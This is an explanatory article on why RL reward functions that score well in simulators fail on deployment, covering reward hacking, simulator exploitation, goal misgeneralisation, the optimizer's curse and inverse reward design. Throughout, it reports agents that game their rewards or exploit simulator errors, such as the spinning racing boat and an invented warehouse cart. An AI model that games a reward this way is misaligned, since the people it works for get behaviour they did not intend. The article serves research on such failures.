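# Reward functions that work in simulation and fail on deployment

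## What does it mean for a reward to work in a simulator and fail outside it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a formula called the reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely next time. Engineers have used it to teach robots to walk, cars to follow lanes and software pilots to dogfight. Early attempts are mostly bad, so the agent does most of its practice in a simulator and moves to real hardware only when training is finished. Some agents that score well in the simulator then do badly in the real world. The simulator may have the physics wrong, or the reward function may reward something other than what its designers wanted, in a way that no simulated run could reveal, and often both are true.

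### Training by trial and error

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The reward function is the formula that gives the agent a number, the reward, at each step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over one run. In many papers, later rewards count slightly less, but this doesn't affect anything below. A simulator is a program that computes what happens after each action, using either programmed physics and rules or a network trained on recordings.

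At the start of training, the policy acts more or less at random. After each batch of runs, the algorithm adjusts the network to make choices that preceded high returns more probable, and over many repetitions the return climbs. The policy's only information about the designers' purpose comes from the reward function, and its only information about the world comes from the simulator, so a mistake in either one directly affects its behaviour.

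There is still a strong case for training in simulation. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out that modern simulators run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, without endangering the machines or anyone near them. They also warn that a policy can do very well in simulation just by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies and corner cases. This is usually called simulator exploitation, meaning behaviour that earns reward only because the simulator is wrong or incomplete. Much of the evidence about such failures comes from robotics. The rest comes mainly from self-driving cars and defence, where nobody can stage millions of real crashes or battles for training.

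### Two gaps

When a policy earns a lower return in the real world than in the simulator, engineers call the drop the sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout and colleagues define the gap for a given policy as the absolute difference between its expected returns in the two environments, and they distinguish it from the difference between the environments themselves. This distinction matters because no simulator copies the world exactly, but a policy that tolerates the differences can still transfer well.

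Both of those returns come out of the same reward function, though. A policy could score exactly as well in the world as in the simulator and still do something its designers would never have accepted. So a third quantity is needed, the intended value: how good the outcome is by the designers' own purposes, whether or not the reward function measures it. The difference between the real return and the intended value is the reward gap. Putting the pieces together:

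simulated return − intended value = (simulated return − real return) + (real return − intended value)

This is true by arithmetic, since the real return cancels. It assumes that somebody can express the intended value on the same scale as the reward, which may be the hard part in practice. The sim-to-real gap is an error about the world, and the reward gap is one about what the designers want. Either can be negative, so they can offset each other and leave a total that looks fine.

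### A warehouse cart

In an invented example, a warehouse trains a cart to carry loads, using a reward function that gives a reward of 1 per delivery. Training produces two policies. The careful one makes 10 deliveries an hour both in simulation and in the real building. The fast one takes corners hard. It makes 14 deliveries an hour in simulation, but on real floors, where the wheels slip, it makes only 11 and damages two loads an hour. Each damaged load costs the warehouse as much as three deliveries are worth.

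| Policy | Simulated return | Real return | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fast | 14 | 11 | 5 |

The fast policy's simulated return overstates its intended value by 9. Three of those points are sim-to-real gap (14 − 11) and six are reward gap (11 − 5). Training compares only the simulated returns in the first column, so it picks the fast policy. More generally, the policy that scores highest in simulation is likely to be one whose score the simulator inflates. The expected size of this excess is called simulation optimisation bias.

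The reward function left out damage, but loads in the simulator cannot break, so adding a penalty of 3 per broken load would not have changed the reward on any run of any policy. In that sense the reward was well specified for the simulator, and no amount of testing there would have shown that anything was missing.

The size of a sim-to-real gap is a poor guide to which error causes the harm. If the engineers correct only the floor friction, the fast policy still outscores the careful one, 11 to 10. If they add only the damage penalty, the fast policy still scores 14, because nothing breaks in the simulator and the penalty never applies. They have to add both breakage to the simulator and the penalty to the reward. Then, at two broken loads an hour, the fast policy scores 14 − 6 = 8, less than the careful one, even with the friction still wrong.

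### Reward hacking depends on the environment

Researchers have a general term for a policy that does well by the written reward and badly by the true one: reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

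J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward formulas are hackable if one policy has a higher return than another under the first formula but a lower return under the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the formulas are unhackable, and raising the return on one can never lower it on the other.

The definition is relative to a set of policies and an environment, and the environment matters most here. In the cart example, one formula counts deliveries and the other subtracts damage from that count. The two formulas give every policy the same score in the simulator, so they are unhackable there. On real floors, the fast policy scores higher on deliveries alone, 11 to 10, but the careful policy scores higher once damage is subtracted, 10 to 5. The pair is therefore hackable on real floors, even though neither formula has changed.

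Skalse and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot to show when a reward can safely leave something out. The robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Their rule of thumb is that a reward can omit things if together they matter less than any single thing it includes. The cart fails this test by a wide margin, because one broken load matters three times as much as a delivery.

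This definition may be too strict to serve as a practical warning. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the full range of policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Nearly every simplified reward is therefore hackable under some policies, even if training never reaches them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents this definition alongside a later one by Laidlaw and colleagues, which adds conditions. The written reward must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs when the policy that maximises the written reward earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The cart also meets this definition if the reference policy is careful driving. Nothing breaks under careful driving, so deliveries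 track value exactly, but the optimiser's choice then delivers a value of 5 where the reference delivered 10.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a matching definition for errors in the physics. It holds the reward fixed and compares two versions of what happens after each action, such as the simulator's and the real world's. The pair is exploitable if some policy scores higher than another under one version and lower under the other. By this test, the cart's friction error is harmless when comparing the fast and careful policies. It inflates the fast policy's score, but the fast policy makes more deliveries than the careful one both in the simulator and on real floors. If the fast policy had made only 9 deliveries on real floors, the friction error alone would have reversed the order. The paper also connects errors in the physics to errors in the reward through an idea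 from inverse reward design, that a written reward is evidence, possibly imperfect, of what its designers intended. On this view, a simulator is similarly imperfect evidence about the world.

Traffic lights are a less artificial example. City agencies weigh delay against emissions, safety and fairness, but traffic simulators expose only some of those quantities. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that introduces mismatches in sensing, command execution, traffic dynamics and reward one at a time, as separate sources of failure. The paper includes the reward gap in the sim-to-real gap, though usage varies. A second, modified simulator stood in for the real city. For the reward tests, it scored controllers on a hidden objective that included quantities the training simulator could not compute, such as carbon dioxide emissions and near-collisions.

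The researchers could not calculate the real objective in the training simulator, so they could not subtract one score from the other. Instead, they measured each controller's shortfall against one trained directly on that objective. Performance fell under all four kinds of mismatch. Remedies already existed for sensing, execution and dynamics, but Al Rafi and colleagues found none for the reward gap and assembled three themselves. Only one was sure never to do worse than leaving the controller alone, because it kept the original controller among its candidates. The "real" city was another simulator, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to actual streets, and the lack of existing remedies for the reward gap seems more informative than those sizes.

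### Why nobody sees the return fall

After deployment, engineers usually can't detect this problem from a drop in the agent's return, because no return is being calculated. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, note that an ordinary agent that has stopped learning no longer needs rewards in a stable environment. The finished policy needs only its observations, so engineers can stop calculating the reward, and often they have to.

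Simulated rewards tend to depend on information that no real sensor provides. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, lists exact velocities, contact forces, object positions and terrain geometry among the variables that a simulator exposes and a physical robot often cannot measure directly. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of rewards that depend on exact collisions. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes driving rewards built from the simulator's record of lane deviation and time to collision as purely an artefact of training that may not match the true objective. *Learning to Fold* (2026), the write-up of a prizewinning entry in a 2026 garment-folding contest, reports that the simulated system relied on distances between key points on the cloth and on success labels from an automatic checker. Neither was available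 on the real robot, so the developer disabled every component that depended on them.

Rewards can be measured in the real world, but this can require extra equipment. Vamplew and Foale mention robot experiments that needed thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers just to evaluate the reward, in tasks such as folding clothes, opening doors and handling fluids. Some goals are hard to measure even with such equipment. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, contrasts the distance to an object, which a program can compute from positions, with cleanliness, which requires other evidence.

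In the warehouse example, suppose the simulator registers a delivery when the load's exact coordinates fall inside the bay, but the real building has no equivalent sensor. The fall from 14 to 11 then goes unrecorded. If the manager installs a counter, it reads 11, which exposes the sim-to-real gap. But 11 is still better than the careful cart's 10, so the counter, if anything, makes the fast policy look like the right choice. Somebody has to open the boxes to find the other six points.

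### Failures that look similar

Some reward loopholes are visible during training. The best-known example, which Skalse and colleagues cite, is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups and never follows the course. This is reward hacking, but the whole failure happens in the training environment, so anyone who watches a replay can spot it. Lee advises engineers to track task success, constraint violations and each component of the reward separately, because a high total can hide a failed task. Tracking these would have revealed the boat's failure but not the cart's, because the cart's damage count of zero was accurate in simulation.

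Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which the reward is correct but the policy learns the wrong goal from it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that is rewarded for collecting a coin and for nothing else. During training, collecting the coin coincides with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learns to head for the end. When the two no longer coincide, the agent still competently makes its way to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

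*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the reward stayed visible throughout. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and trained alongside an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following, and its reward fell further and further below zero. The reward function scored the failure correctly at every step, unlike the delivery count, which would have shown the fast cart doing well.

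Goal misgeneralisation falls entirely under the sim-to-real gap, because the return drops while the reward gap is zero. One cannot distinguish it from bad physics by calculating the gaps alone, so one has to look at what the policy does. When Shah and colleagues flipped an agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a loss of capability and not as pursuit of a wrong goal. More varied training can fix goal misgeneralisation. In another of their experiments, agents trained on 25-step runs kept gathering shields long after the monsters had gone, and training on 100-step runs, which included monster-free stretches, fixed this. More variety of that sort would have done little for the cart, because nothing would have broken however much its engineers varied the floors, the loads and the layout of the aisles.

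## Why does optimisation find a simulator's errors?

In the warehouse example, the simulated floors gripped too well, which favoured the cart that cornered hard. Even a simulator that overrates some policies and underrates others by the same amount can still do harm, because training keeps the policy with the highest score, and a policy can score highly either because it is good or because the simulator's errors favour it.

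Suppose that every available controller would score 10 on deployment, and that the simulator scores each one 2 points too high or too low, with equal chance. Each simulated score is then correct on average. If an engineer tries two controllers and keeps the one with the better score, there is a ¾ chance that at least one scores 12 and a ¼ chance that both score 8, so the winner's simulated score averages ¾ × 12 + ¼ × 8 = 11. With ten controllers, the chance that all of them score 8 is 1 in 1,024, and the winner's simulated score averages just under 12. The winner would still score 10 on deployment. Running it again in the same simulator won't expose the error, because the error comes from the simulator's physics and not from luck in one run.

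Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so the more options an optimiser compares, the more it tends to overestimate the one that scores highest. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of three equally good options looks 0.85 better than it is on average, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of a hundred 2.51. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. A training run compares far more than a hundred policies, but similar policies share most of their errors, so the effective number of independent comparisons is smaller.

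The overstatement shrinks when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) give corrected figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With a spacing of one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (their original paper had 0.22) and the best option ranks first 73% of the time. With a spacing of three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is only 0.07. Small errors can therefore matter a lot when the candidates are close in quality, as they probably are late in training.

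### The bias in symbols

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the mathematics for robots that train on many copies of a simulator. Each copy has its own masses, frictions, delays and other parameters, together written ξ, which a program draws at random from distributions that the engineers choose. Engineers call this domain randomisation. Write J(θ, ξ) for the expected return, in copy ξ, of the policy whose network has weights θ, and J(θ) for its average over all the copies that could be drawn. Nobody can train on all of them, so training maximises the average over a sample of n:

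Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)]

For a policy fixed in advance, this is an unbiased estimate of J(θ). The simulation optimisation bias is the expected difference between the best score in the sample and the best score attainable over the whole family:

b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

Both maximums are over all policies, and the expectation E is over possible samples. The bias b is never negative. To see why, let θ* be the policy with the highest J. In any sample, the top score is at least as high as the score of θ*, because θ* is one of the candidates. Averaging over all samples gives E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ J(θ*), so b ≥ 0. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a maximum is never less than the maximum of the averages.

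Trying more controllers raises the bias, and scoring each of them on more simulators lowers it. Return to the controllers that are all worth 10, and suppose that each additional simulator makes its own independent error of 2 points, up or down. The winner's average score is then:

| | 1 simulator | 2 simulators | 4 simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 controllers | 11.00 | 10.75 | 10.55 |
| Best of 10 controllers | 12.00 | 11.89 | 11.45 |

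Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, with a 70% chance of Venus. The person controls only how far the spring extends and wants to fly as low as possible. With the paper's numbers, a setting of 0.5 metres gives no flight on Mars and 1.5 metres gives none on Venus, so training on one randomly drawn planet (n = 1) produces a setting that appears perfect. But on Venus, the Mars setting throws the person 169 metres up, and even the best single setting for someone who doesn't know the planet, about 1.25 metres, gives an average flight of about 30 metres. The bias at n = 1 is therefore about 30 metres. Muratore and colleagues put it at about 0.9 at n = 30.

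### A stopping rule

The bias itself is intractable to compute, since it depends on the best policy over the whole family. Muratore and colleagues work instead with the optimality gap, the amount by which a candidate policy θᶜ falls short of that best policy, and estimate it from a sample:

G(θᶜ) = max J(θ) − J(θᶜ)

Ĝₙ(θᶜ) = max Ĵₙ(θ) − Ĵₙ(θᶜ)

If the candidate did not train on the sampled simulators, the estimate exceeds the true gap by exactly b on average, so it errs on the cautious side. This excess shrinks or stays the same as n grows. With three simulators, A, B and C, a policy's average score over all three equals the mean of its average scores over the pairs AB, AC and BC. Choosing the best policy separately for each pair gives a mean score at least as high as any single policy can achieve on all three. The expected best score therefore falls or stays level as n goes from two to three,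 and the same argument works for any n. The candidate's expected score doesn't change, so the estimated gap also falls or stays level on average.

Their training method, SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), uses this estimate to decide when to stop:

1. Draw a set of simulators, five at first, and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw new simulators and train a reference policy on those, starting from the candidate's weights. Do this 20 times, with new simulators each time.
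3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on that reference's own simulators, from identical starting states. The reference's lead is an estimate of the optimality gap.
4. Where the candidate scores higher, look for a better policy among the other references, and if there is none, count the gap as zero. This step is necessary because training doesn't always find the best policy.
5. Resample the recorded leads 1,000 times to obtain an upper limit on the gap, with about 95% confidence.
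6. Stop if the limit is at or below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, enlarge the sets of simulators and train a new candidate.

The price is 21 training runs per round, only one of which produces a policy that anyone might deploy.

In 2019, Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two laboratory machines. The ball-balancer tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre, and the cart-pole moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. The upper limits ended at 46.42 points of return for the ball-balancer and 55.14 for the cart-pole, within their thresholds of 50 and 60. The team then ran each policy 40 times on the real ball-balancer and 10 times on the real cart-pole, with no further training. Policies trained on a single simulator set to the manufacturer's values had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they failed in all but two ball-balancer runs and in every cart-pole run.

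Most of the policies trained with randomisation did transfer, including those from SPOTA and from EPOpt, an older method that also trains on varied simulators but concentrates on the worst results. The experiment is therefore better evidence for randomisation than for the stopping rule. On the cart-pole, even the policies trained with randomisation lost more performance in the move to hardware than they had on the ball-balancer. Muratore and colleagues suspected effects they had not modelled, such as heavy wear on the plastic gear that drives the cart.

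### What randomisation buys

A policy that relies on one exact friction value does badly in copies of the simulator with other values, so training across copies favours behaviour that works in most of them. Training this way also saves engineers some painstaking calibration. Aljalbout and colleagues list four-legged walking, dexterous robot hands and champion-level drone racing among the method's successes.

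The choice of what to vary makes a large difference. For robot arms guided by cameras, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the camera position and the table height raised real-world success more than varying the background, the lighting or the clutter on the table. Varying all five together worked best.

Engineers sometimes learn what they should have varied in simulation only when they test a policy on hardware. *HuMBLE* (2026), which presents a method for teaching humanoids to move in a human style, reports excessively stiff ankles when the final policy first ran on a real Unitree G1 robot. In response, the team added random roughness to the simulated ground.

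### Physics that no copy contains

The formula for b covers only simulators, not real robots. Its "true" optimum is the best average over the simulators the engineers chose to allow, and it applies to a real machine only if that machine behaves like another simulator drawn from the same family. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say that nobody can guarantee it for a real system.

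If every copy leaves out the same effect, every copy can have the same error for a given controller. In the example above, if each controller's error of 2 points is the same in every simulator, the best of ten still scores almost 12 on average after a thousand simulators. Aljalbout and colleagues list several effects that simulators usually omit, including wear, temperature changes and the drop in battery voltage under load. Varying the friction adds none of these effects, although a policy that tolerates weak motors may also tolerate a drop in battery voltage.

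Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, make this limit precise for walking robots. Changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding some pattern of extra torque at the joints. Engineers can change only the parameters that the simulator exposes, and these act only through its built-in equations, so they cannot produce many of the possible patterns. On this account, randomisation succeeds only if the simulator can produce the pattern that matches the difference between it and the real robot. This condition is probably too strict, because their own policies trained with randomisation walked on a real laboratory floor, on a robot with a type of gearing whose friction they say simplified simulator models fail to capture.

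Larger omissions did make those policies fail. Cha and colleagues put springs in the joints of a simulated humanoid, which no training copy had, and commanded it to walk at 0.8 metres per second. Policies trained with ordinary randomisation had averaged 0.42 without the springs. With the springs, two of them collapsed and a third did not move forward. The proposed alternative adds torques from small neural networks with random weights, redrawn for each run, so that the errors in training are far more varied. Policies trained this way slowed from 0.83 to 0.36 with the springs but kept walking. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary policies were already slow without the springs, but the real robot gave a similar result. On a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick, every policy trained with ordinary randomisation fell, and every policy trained with the random networks stayed up.

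Collecting more data has the same problem when the simulator is a model fitted to records. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, built an artificial refugee-resettlement problem in which no way of matching refugees to cities could beat random assignment. They then applied a published method that fits a model to past outcomes, chooses placements that score well under it and estimates the benefit from modelled outcomes. The method produced an estimated employment gain of around 60%. A common precaution is to fit one model for choosing placements and another, on separate data, for scoring them. This removes the bias if the errors are purely random. Bastani and colleagues show that it can fail if both models err in the same direction, for instance because both have the wrong form. This can happen even when the models predict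 held-out data accurately.

Randomisation also can't supply a cost that the reward formula omits, such as the cart's broken loads.

### The cost of covering everything

One policy for all conditions usually can't match a specialist in each. In the catapult example, someone who knows the planet avoids the flight entirely, while the best general setting gives a flight of 30 metres on average. That 30 metres is the simulation optimisation bias at n = 1, and it is an illusory improvement unless the person can identify the planet. Engineers who can measure their robot therefore have a reason to randomise less.

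Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measurement with randomisation on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator stood in for the real pendulum, and its mass and length were hidden from the training program. Policies trained on wrong initial guesses of these values scored −771, where closer to zero is better. Estimating the values from ten runs on the stand-in, then training on those estimates, raised the score to −344. Randomising over a wide range that included the true values, without measuring anything, gave −749, which was statistically indistinguishable from the score for the wrong guesses. Policies trained on the widest range may also have needed longer training than they got. Rizvi and Tomar chose a case that favours measurement, with only two unknowns and the right equations, and they expect randomisation to be more useful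 when the simulator lacks some of the physics.

Some roboticists think the effort to make policies transferable has gone too far. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) argues that this effort can stop a policy from learning well in the first place, that excessive randomisation makes policies conservative, and that the practice has fallen out of use in favour of careful measurement. The last claim seems overstated, since many of the 2026 papers above still randomise.

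Their main complaint is about realism in general and rests on a scaling argument. A learning robot explores by sending its joints to random target positions. The stiffness a joint needs to hold a position against gravity grows with the robot's mass times its length. If a robot is made c times larger in every direction, its mass grows by a factor of c³ and the required stiffness by c⁴, but its motors' available torque grows only by c³. In a large humanoid with realistic settings, random exploration therefore quickly drives the motors to their limits, and the robot learns slowly. Softer settings make learning easier but transfer badly.

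Morgenstein and colleagues propose using two simulators. One policy learns the movement in an idealised simulator with no joint friction, delays or torque limits. A second policy then learns to imitate that movement in a simulator closely matched to the hardware. They used this method on Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, where several of them work, and ran the second policy on the robot without further training. This shows that the approach can work, but they report no comparison with a policy trained the usual way. *HuMBLE* takes a milder precaution, switching on the rough ground only halfway through training so that it doesn't interfere with learning the style of movement.

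Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of excessive caution in *Beyond Domain Randomization*. They put a 15-kilogram load on a simulated two-legged robot weighing about 19 kilograms. A policy trained with loads of up to 3 kilograms completed about 3% of its walking segments. A policy trained with loads of up to 20 kilograms stayed up, but it crouched so deeply that it was walking on its knees, and Dai and colleagues counted every segment as a failure. The reward penalised a low body only slightly. By its formula, sinking 20 centimetres subtracted 0.04 per step, while following the commanded velocity could add more than 2. The crouch may therefore have scored well under the reward as written.

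Fitting the simulator to recorded motion was not reliable either. It gave 96% success with the load, but on slippery ground it estimated friction at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the resulting policy never succeeded. Dai and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the robot's motion, corrected it with about 30 minutes of data from the target conditions, and retrained the narrow policy inside it. On the real robot, the original narrow policy failed every time, while the retrained one succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on oiled ground.

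Training can also exploit errors in a learned simulator. When Dai and colleagues fitted one to data from a single policy, it predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed immediately in the reference simulator. They collected data from many policies to reduce such errors, and they subtracted reward where the learned simulator's several predictions disagreed. Without that penalty, success on simulated slippery ground fell from 93.6% to 77.6%, which they attribute to the policy exploiting regions where the learned simulator was unreliable. With a penalty ten times as large, success fell to 60.4% because the policy explored too little.

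## Why does tuning a reward until the agent behaves well hide its faults?

Engineers write a reward formula, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, change the weights or the terms, and train again until they like the result. Knox, Allievi and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and corresponded with some of the research teams. All eight teams that described how they had arrived at their rewards had worked this way.

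Tuning stops once the behaviour looks right, so it removes only the faults that show up in the behaviour the designer watches. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in these papers, such as cars driving in circles to collect points, and they suspect that the designers had seen such behaviour and tuned it away. But an engineer who watched the warehouse cart in simulation would have no reason to change anything. Tuning also makes good behaviour in the simulator weaker evidence that the reward is sound, because the engineer kept adjusting the formula until that behaviour appeared.

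Knox and colleagues argue that tuning fits the reward to one simulator, one training algorithm and one length of training. They suspect that designers compare candidate rewards on short runs and then train for longer with the best one, which gives the agent time to find loopholes it didn't reach in the short runs. They accept tuning of reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour thought to be helpful, if it stays separate from the true reward. They also accept revising the true reward when watching the agent changes the designer's understanding of the task. In 2021 they had no measurements to support their argument and knew of no research on the consequences of such tuning.

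### An agent that must eat and drink

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Their experiments used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The true score is the number of fed steps, so the researchers could check every reward against it.

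They trained agents on 5,196 of these reward functions with Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, and ranked the rewards by true score. Then they changed one training setting, ranked the rewards again, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave a tau of 0.11. Changing the discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards, from 0.99 to 0.8 gave 0.07. A reward's rank under one setting was therefore almost useless for predicting its rank under another.

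Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since each score was an average over only ten runs, but the most extreme cases held up when the researchers ran them 1,000 more times. One reward function averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 fed steps over all of training with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8. However, changing the discount factor also changes what the agent is trying to maximise, so varying the learning rate is the cleaner test.

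Switching algorithms had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared Q-learning with three neural-network methods, PPO, A2C and DDQN, on 107 rewards written by human experts. The taus ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs DDQN still did far better, but the upper bound on its average was only about 183,000. The original 232,055 was probably inflated because the researchers had picked the most extreme pair, the selection effect described in the previous section.

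### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. They checked each final reward by computing the behaviour that maximises it, so any failure was due to the reward and not the learning. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) did when they were in opposite corners.

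One participant's reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for being fed and not thirsty. This ranking is sensible, but the best policy under it depends on how far the food is from the water. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking averages about 0.45 a step without ever eating. On a rough calculation that ignores discounting, an agent that walks to food 3 steps away, eats until it gets thirsty and then returns averages about 0.62, so it does better by making the trip. When the food is 9 steps away, thirst cuts short 61% of the trips and the average falls to about 0.38, so the agent does better by staying at the water and going hungry. A designer who tested only the shorter distance would see the agent eat and drink as intended and miss the fault.

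Most of the experts (83%) chose reward values by ranking how good each condition was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Nearly all (97%) added reward shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

Many participants had also tried a better reward and discarded it. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had rejected one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With DDQN, one participant's discarded reward scored 138,092, while their final choice scored 1,031. This is a loose test of overfitting, because a participant may never have meant to use the algorithm on which the discarded reward did better. The study also covers only one toy task, which has an agreed true score that many real tasks lack.

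Dropping the shaping and rewarding only the true score doesn't always work. *Hyperagents* (2026), in which AI agents write rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, includes a task where the robot must raise its torso as high as possible. A reward for torso height alone always produced a robot that stood as tall as it could. To get higher, the robot has to jump, but it must crouch first, which temporarily lowers its reward.

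### A written reward as evidence

A designer who has checked a reward in some environments knows only that it works in those. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and infers which true rewards would have led a reasonably competent designer to write that formula for those training environments.

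The method describes each route by its features, such as the number of cells of each terrain it crosses. A reward is a list of weights w, one per feature, and the reward for a route is the sum of each count times its weight, written w·φ. Write w̃ for the weights the designer wrote down, w* for the true ones, and φ(w̃) for the average counts when an agent follows w̃ in the training environment. The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce truly good behaviour there:

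P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ(w̃))

A larger β assumes a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ(w̃)) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the prior probability of w*, before anyone has seen the written reward. Z(w*) is the sum of exp(β w*·φ(v)) over every reward v the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w*) means that a candidate w* becomes more probable only if the written reward leads to behavior that w* scores higher than the behavior the alternatives lead to, not merely because w* scores everything highly.

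Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt to grass. The training map has no lava, and the designer never thinks of it. The lava count is then zero for every reward the designer could have written, so the weight on lava multiplies zero in the numerator and in every term of Z, and it cancels. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the designer's reward leaves the probabilities for the lava weight unchanged. A written weight of zero on lava is therefore no evidence that lava is harmless. The same holds for the penalty for breaking a load in the warehouse simulator, where nothing breaks.

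### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Uncertainty about the reward changes behaviour only if the agent uses it. Maximising the average over the possible rewards isn't enough, because that amounts to planning with a single, averaged reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible true rewards and choose the route with the best worst case:

best route = argmax over routes of [ min over sampled w of w·φ(route) ]

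On real floors, the fast cart scores 11 if damage carries no penalty and 5 if each broken load carries a penalty of 3, while the careful cart scores 10 either way. A planner that maximises the average score picks the careful cart only if it assigns the damage penalty a probability above 1 in 6. The worst-case planner compares 5 with 10 and picks the careful cart, provided at least one sampled reward penalises damage.

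Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it more reliable to take the worst case separately at each step than once for a whole route. They suggest this is because a single sampled reward then has to give a low score to only one kind of terrain, not all of them at once. They also had to choose a reference point, because the worst case depends on where zero lies. If an engineer measures all features relative to one action, that action scores zero under every candidate reward, and the planner rejects any alternative that scores worse under even one of them. Measuring relative to the average feature counts from training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map.

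The experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In one simple version, the robot could identify lava but had no reliable reward weight for it. In another, it had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but on the test map one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. In both versions, the worst-case planner entered lava less often than a planner that optimized the reward exactly as written.

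In harder versions, the robot received only 50 numbers describing each cell, with no label for lava. When the designer wrote the reward directly as a formula on those numbers, the method worked about as well as before. When the designer first trained a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target, every planner did worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

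### What designers may not have

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, lists what the method requires: the written reward, the set of rewards the designer could have written, and the behaviour each would produce in a fixed training environment. Computing that behaviour means solving a planning problem for every alternative, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum over these alternatives. The candidates must also include something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, for instance, probably no weighted sum of those values would capture what the designer wants.

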